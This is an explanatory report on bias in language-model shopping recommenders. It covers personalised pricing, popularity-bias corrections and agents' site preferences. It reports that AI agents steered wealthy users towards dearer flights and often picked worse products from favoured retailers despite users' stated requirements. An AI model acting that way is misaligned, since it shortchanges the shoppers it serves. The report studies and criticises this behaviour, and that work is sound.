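Recommending more expensive products to some people differs from charging them more for the same product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, uses the term "surveillance pricing" for setting individual prices for the same goods or services based on personal data. Suppose a shop infers that Ruth is a well-paid doctor because her parcels go to a hospital. If it charges her $50 for a kettle that costs everyone else $40, that is surveillance pricing. An agent is steering her if it fills her list with $90 kettles, even though she could buy the $40 kettle at the same price as everyone else.

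An auditor can detect surveillance pricing by checking the price of one product from two accounts. Every flight in the Cisco and Carnegie Mellon experiment had one price for all users, so that check would have found no difference. To detect steering, auditors have to compare whole lists of recommendations. A shopper who suspects steering can search the shop herself and buy the $40 kettle at that price, but one who trusts the agent may never find out about it. A personal price is harder to avoid, though the shopper at least knows which product she is paying for.

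Sellers can use data about shoppers both to set prices and to choose which products to show them. In January 2025, the FTC published early findings from documents supplied by six companies that act as intermediaries or advisers on pricing, including Mastercard and the consultancy McKinsey. The intermediaries in the study had at least 250 clients, among them grocery and clothing shops. FTC staff found that the companies' tools could set prices and discounts using data such as location, demographics and mouse movements, and could also show a shopper higher-priced products. In one example, a person profiled as a new parent sees more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of search results.

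That example closely resembles what the agents did with flights, but the FTC's examples were hypothetical because the law protects the companies' trade secrets. The FTC's findings describe what the tools can do and don't measure how much more anyone paid. The experiment with agents measured price differences precisely, but only for invented users.

An assistant that compares shops could also make the two practices harder to tell apart. If ChatGPT personalises its ranking of merchants further, as OpenAI expects, Ruth might see a $50 offer for a kettle first while her neighbour sees a $40 offer for the same kettle first, even though neither merchant set a personal price. For Ruth, the result would be the same as surveillance pricing unless she looked at the other offers.

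American regulators have so far concentrated on prices set by sellers. In August 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it now calls personalised pricing. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Regarding ‘Personalized Pricing’* (2026), the statement would not ban the practice. In it, the FTC warns that a company may break the law if shoppers reasonably expect one price for everyone and the company doesn't clearly disclose that it used their data to set their price. The disclosure should explain why the price is personal and what type of data the company used.

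All five examples that Greenberg Traurig lists involve a company that charges or quotes someone a higher price, such as a grocery chain that charges a family more for milk because several children live in the household. An agent that recommends a more expensive flight at its normal price does not fit these examples. If the agent presented that flight as the cheapest available, the general law against deception might still apply.

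In October 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies to provide information about how they personalise prices and pay. *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) lists them as JetBlue, Delta, United, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. The list doesn't include any of the companies whose models steered wealthy users towards more expensive flights.

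## Methods for reducing popularity and source bias

Companies can correct bias in a recommender without waiting for a regulator, but their options depend on how much of the model they control. Ma and colleagues point out that rewriting the prompt or reordering the finished list works even with another company's closed model. Changing the training data or the model's parameters can address deeper causes of bias, but few shops have the access to do this. Simply asking for less popular items gave mixed results, as did the reweighting and reranking that Jiang and colleagues tried, so researchers have since proposed more elaborate methods.

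### Guidelines written outside the recommending model

*Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* describes NPRec, a method that leaves the recommending model unchanged and adds short descriptions of the user's taste to its prompt. NPRec's developers don't trust a prompt that merely asks for less bias, because the same biased model would then have to separate the user's taste from an item's general popularity. They use a separate, much smaller program to do this instead.

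A language model first reads each user's history together with the item the user chose next, and describes the pattern, such as a liking for family-oriented themes. Software then groups similar descriptions from all users into a shared pool of guidelines. Both steps happen in advance and use only training data. The pool is still biased, since a language model wrote it, but the bias is in text that another program can score.

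A small neural network then estimates how well each guideline fits a particular user and candidate item, given the item's popularity in the training data. It repeats the estimate with blanks in place of the user and the item, so that only popularity remains. This is the counterfactual check:

guideline score = fit with user, item and popularity − β × fit with popularity alone

The number β sets the strength of the correction. Suppose β is 1 and the guideline "well-reviewed bestsellers" scores 0.9 for Ruth, the invented kettle buyer, and 0.8 on popularity alone. Subtracting the second score from the first leaves 0.1. "Practical goods that are easy to grip" scores 0.6 for Ruth and 0.1 on popularity, which leaves 0.5, so NPRec puts that guideline in the prompt. In a published example about a farmer's film history, the guideline chosen without the correction was about 1990s drama and was more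 common than 94% of the pool. With the correction, NPRec replaced it with one about characters who overcome adversity, which was more common than 31% of the pool.

The developers tested NPRec on film ratings and on Amazon records for CDs and books. Each list of 20 candidates contained two items the user had chosen and 18 random ones, so random guessing would rank a chosen item first 10% of the time.

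| Right item in first place | Films | CDs | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, plain prompt | 23.7% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 with NPRec | 36.3% | 26.0% | 30.9% |
| Best conventional recommender | 34.0% | 32.0% | 26.2% |

Accuracy rose on all three datasets, though a conventional recommender remained better for CDs. Part of the gain came from simply having guidelines. Subtracting popularity accounted for about 60% of the improvement in recall (the share of the two chosen items that the model found) on films and books, but only 20% on CDs. Random guidelines from the pool reduced recall on CDs to 0.16, compared with 0.28 for the plain prompt.

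The evidence on exposure is weaker. NPRec's developers compared it only with other corrections, so their figures don't show how much popularity bias it removes from an uncorrected model. With the small model Qwen3.5 4B, NPRec recommended 23.7% of the less popular half of the CDs to at least one user, compared with 20.7% for D2LR and 20.2% for SPRec, which both retrain the model. But the typical CD NPRec recommended was more popular, with about 1.7 times as many recorded interactions as the typical CD D2LR recommended.

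NPRec measures popularity by counting interactions in the dataset, so it may miss a brand that is famous in the pre-training text but sells little in the shop. Zac and Gal distinguish between these two kinds of popularity.

### Popularity labels in the prompt

*Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes FairLRM, a prompting method that requires no training. FairLRM labels the 20% of items with the most interactions as popular and the rest as niche. It then labels users by the share of popular items among their choices, with a threshold of either 50% or 80%. The prompt includes these rules and an instruction to recommend more popular items to users who prefer them and more niche items to the others.

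Luo and colleagues call this a semantic approach because the prompt explains how popularity relates to users' preferences, whereas most corrective prompts rely on a word such as "diverse". They tested it on film and book ratings with Qwen-max and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. With Qwen-max and the 50% threshold, the share of niche items that reached at least one user rose from 1.3% to 6.2% for films and from 69.6% to 81.8% for books. The mix of popular and niche items also moved closer to its target. The gains depended on the model and the threshold, and with Llama and the 80% threshold, film coverage fell from 3.6% to 2.9%.

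The user labels can explain little of the film result. Under the 50% rule, only nine of the 138,493 MovieLens users counted as niche, so the model was told to recommend more popular films to nearly everyone, yet coverage of niche films rose. The item information probably mattered more. A simpler prompt that included popularity ranks reached 4.5% coverage with Qwen-max. Adding a request for diversity reduced coverage to 2.4%, which fits Deldjoo's finding that requests for variety can narrow the range of recommendations.

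Luo and colleagues also report better accuracy, but their figures conflict. For books, Qwen-max with FairLRM has an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.715 and a mean reciprocal rank of 0.035. Every user had at least nine books in the test data, so this F1 score requires nearly seven hits in an average list of ten. With that many hits, the first would come early in the list, and the mean reciprocal rank could not be below 0.2. At least one of the two measures must differ from its definition in the paper, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

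### Websites that shopping agents favour

An agent that searches the web can disadvantage a seller because of the site that lists the product, whether or not the product is popular. Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Source Preference in the Wild* with 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The agents handled 4,822 requests, 1,500 for products and the rest for accommodation and academic papers. Each search returned up to ten real results, each with a title, some text and a web address.

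A language model may choose a site's results because they are better or higher on the page, so Song and colleagues controlled for both. Another language model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing site names or addresses. It agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. The researchers then ran each list of ten results ten times, shifting every result by one place each time. They could then compare, for example, a Walmart kettle and an eBay kettle that met the same requirements when each was in third place.

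They turned these comparisons into a rating for each site, taking into account which rivals it had faced, and converted the rating into a preference score:

preference score = (e^r − 1) / (e^r + 1 + v × e^(r/2))

Here r is the site's rating relative to the average site, and v reflects how often the agent picks both items or neither. If r is 0.5 and v is 2, the score is 0.12, so the agent would pick the site's items 12 percentage points more often than those of an average site.

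All 12 models favoured Walmart, by 11 to 25 points. Most also favoured Amazon, but GPT-5.4-nano avoided it. Only two models significantly favoured Target, so the preference did not extend to every large retailer.

The agent's preference for certain sites often outweighed the user's requirements. Song and colleagues compared pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other, counting only cases where the agent picked exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the agent picked the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and types of request). It did so only 2% of the time in the reverse case, and 19% of the time when it had no clear preference between the sites. The good reasons a shopper may have to trust a familiar retailer hardly justify choosing a product that fails one more of her stated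 requirements.

To test whether the site's name affected the models' choices, the researchers swapped the site names shown for two products and kept the titles and descriptions the same. When a product was listed under a favoured shopping site, GPT-5.6-Luna picked it 27 percentage points more often, Gemini 3.7 Flash 39 points and Llama-4-Maverick 65 points. A small seller could therefore gain or lose sales from AI shoppers by choosing a different marketplace.

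Hiding site names and addresses weakened the preference for certain sites. Restoring them widened the gap between favoured and disfavoured sites by nearly 12 points on average, mostly because of the web address. An assistant could choose products with this information hidden and add the links afterwards, but the remaining text may still give clues to what was hidden, as it may when a profile field is blocked.

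### Prices, prompts and balanced training

Missing information was one cause of the preference. When a request included a price limit but a result had no price, some agents reasoned that the favoured site was usually cheap. Song and colleagues tried three remedies on pairs of products that met the same requirements. They added the same suitable price to both products, wrote in the prompt that the web address had nothing to do with price, or wrote that the disfavoured retailer usually sells cheap products. The table shows how often each model picked the product from the favoured site, where 50% would mean no preference.

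| Model | No remedy | Price added | "Address unrelated to price" | "Other retailer is cheap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 69% | 65% | 68% | 52% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 96% | 89% | 97% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 66% | 83% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96% | 94% | 98% | 74% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 88% | 59% | 88% | 76% |

The neutral instruction had almost no effect. Adding the price reduced the bias in every model, but only slightly in Qwen3.5-27B. Telling the model that the disfavoured retailer was cheap also worked on all five models, but it replaces one assumption with another that may be false, and a shop would have to know which sites its model disfavours.

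Retraining came closest to removing a preference, but training on accurate choices can also create a bias towards a site whose products are usually better. Researchers trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products, always rewarding them for choosing the product that better met the request. When an invented site carried the better product in 80% of the pairs, the models later picked that site 70% to 75% of the time, even between equally good products.

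The same mechanism can correct a preference. Before training, the models picked Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54% to 63% of equal pairs. After training on pairs in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, they picked it in 50% to 52%. The initial preferences were much milder than those in the table, so balanced training may not work as well on a model that picks the favoured site 96% of the time.

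### One correction for sellers and shoppers

A correction for sellers can make recommendations worse for some shoppers, so a few methods try to treat both sides together. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining*, propose one called FUDLR, which removes the influence of training examples that increase bias. They applied it to BIGRec, the fine-tuned system that Jiang and colleagues had tested, with a newer Llama model. The measure of bias covers both sides:

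combined bias = a × popularity bias + (1 − a) × difference between men's and women's recommendations

The weight a determines how much each side counts. For a random tenth of the training examples, software estimates how much the combined bias would change if the model had never seen each example. It then selects a small set to remove, weighing the expected reduction in bias against the loss of accuracy. Retraining without those examples would take more than a day, so FUDLR makes one calculated adjustment instead:

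parameter change ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × sum of the gradients of the selected examples

Here n is the number of training examples. An example's gradient describes how the model's error on that example changes as the parameters change, and H describes how quickly the average gradient changes. The adjustment changes only a small part added to the model, and the correction took about an hour and a half.

On films, the combined correction improved every measure that Li and colleagues report, but only slightly. The less popular 80% of films filled 32.63% of the places in five-item lists, up from 32.56%, or about one extra place in 1,400. The measured difference between men's and women's recommendations shrank by 0.35%. The hit rate rose from 2.2% to 2.3%, or five more hits in 5,000 test cases.

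Li and colleagues also tested the correction for popularity alone on Amazon video games, where the less popular group's share rose from 41.6% to 42.1%. FUDLR does not reduce accuracy, but it changes very little. The reweighting and reranking methods of Jiang and colleagues each cut the hit rate on games by about half in this experiment, although they had barely reduced accuracy in the original tests. How much a correction reduces accuracy evidently depends on the system and data as well as the method.

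### What equal exposure costs shoppers

Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026), in *Equity by Design?*, measured how much relevance is lost when every seller is guaranteed a minimum number of places in recommendation lists. They started with a recommender's estimates of how relevant each product was to each shopper, then searched for the lists with the highest total relevance that met the guarantee. They used a conventional recommender, but the same calculation works with relevance scores from a language model.

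An invented example with four shoppers and three kettles shows the effect. The numbers are the relevance of each kettle to each shopper.

| Shopper | Kettle A, large seller | Kettle B, large seller | Kettle C, small seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

If each shopper sees one kettle, the recommender can show shopper 4 the small seller's kettle C instead of kettle A without lowering total relevance, because both suit her equally well. Guaranteeing kettle B a place as well means showing it to one of the other shoppers instead of A, which lowers total relevance by about 3%, from 3.5 to 3.4.

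With two kettles per shopper, the most relevant lists are A and B for the first three shoppers and A and C for the fourth, for a total relevance of 6.7. Kettle C then has one of the eight places. Guaranteeing every seller two places means replacing B with C for shopper 3. Total relevance falls by only 6%, but the whole loss falls on shopper 3, whose list drops in relevance from 1.7 to 1.3, or 24%. If she had liked C as much as B, the replacement would not have reduced relevance.

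Seputis and colleagues found the same pattern in data from MovieLens, Amazon reviews and a simulation. Even the strictest guarantee barely reduced average relevance when each shopper got one recommendation, but it reduced relevance by 15% to 25% when each got ten. A guarantee half as strict reduced it much less. In a test with 500 Amazon shoppers and 500 products, ten-item lists kept about 95% of their possible relevance.

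They attribute the small loss in suitability for single recommendations to diverse tastes, since almost every product is then close to someone's first choice. The loss is large when most shoppers want the same few products, and it grows with the length of the list because each further place goes to a less suitable item. The explanation is plausible, but the MovieLens result for single recommendations may be trivial. The dataset had 943 users and 1,680 films, so if the test used all of them, one recommendation per user could not reach every film. The most places that every film could be guaranteed would then be zero, and a guarantee of zero places does not change the recommendations.

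The strictest guarantee also comes close to the equal-shares standard, which ignores differences in quality. Tying exposure to relevance would probably harm shoppers less, because a seller whose product suits few people would be guaranteed fewer places.

Seputis and colleagues tried to spread the loss of relevance more evenly by minimising the average loss among the worst-served groups of shoppers. Suppose one set of lists reduces relevance by 5%, 5%, 10% and 30% for four groups, and another reduces it by 14% for every group. The first has the lower overall average, 12.5%, but its two worst-served groups lose 20% on average, so a method that minimises the average loss for the worst-served half would choose the second. In the tests, this method made relevance more equal across groups based on favourite genres or product categories.

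Moderate guarantees increased simulated sales, but this result depends heavily on the setup. Each seller had a single item, which disappeared once sold, so spreading recommendations kept many shoppers from competing for the same item. This setup resembles a second-hand marketplace such as Vinted, where Seputis works, more than a shop that stocks many units of each product. The increase in sales value is even weaker evidence, because the simulation assigned higher values to less popular products.

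Exposure can also leave shoppers worse off without helping the seller. *Give the Long-tail More SPACE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study of venue recommenders that don't use language models, describes a popular place that every user can reach and an obscure one that none can. If the obscure place gets 30 of 100 recommendations, 30 users get a useless suggestion and its owner gains no visitors. The equivalent in product recommendation would be recommending a small maker to shoppers in countries where it doesn't deliver.

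### Shopping data, group labels and live tests

The methods differ in how directly researchers tested them on shopping and in the labels they need.

| Method | Shopping data | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| NPRec | Amazon CDs and books | None for people; interaction counts for items |
| FairLRM | None; film and book ratings | Popularity class of each item and user |
| Price or prompt remedies for source preference | Web results for product requests | For the prompt that worked, the disfavoured site |
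| Balanced training for source preference | Web results for product requests | Site of each product |
| FUDLR | Amazon games, for popularity only | Gender, to correct the shoppers' side |
| Guaranteed places for sellers | Amazon reviews | Shopper groups, to protect the worst-served |

Of these methods, only FUDLR and Gan and Dong's reranker for gender and age cues need demographic labels. None uses the gender or ethnicity of sellers, so a shop could apply any of them without knowing whether women-owned or minority-owned businesses had benefited.

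None of the experiments on these methods involved real customers. The closest evidence is Taobao's live test, described in *RecGPT Technical Report*, which ran from 17 to 20 June 2025. The new system spread page views more widely, and its click-through rates varied less between products of different popularity, which suggests that customers did not ignore the less popular goods. But the test compared two whole recommenders, so it can't show which part of the new one caused the improvement. It was also shorter than the two weeks between updates of Taobao's model, so it can't show whether exposure stays more even once the model learns from clicks on its own recommendations.
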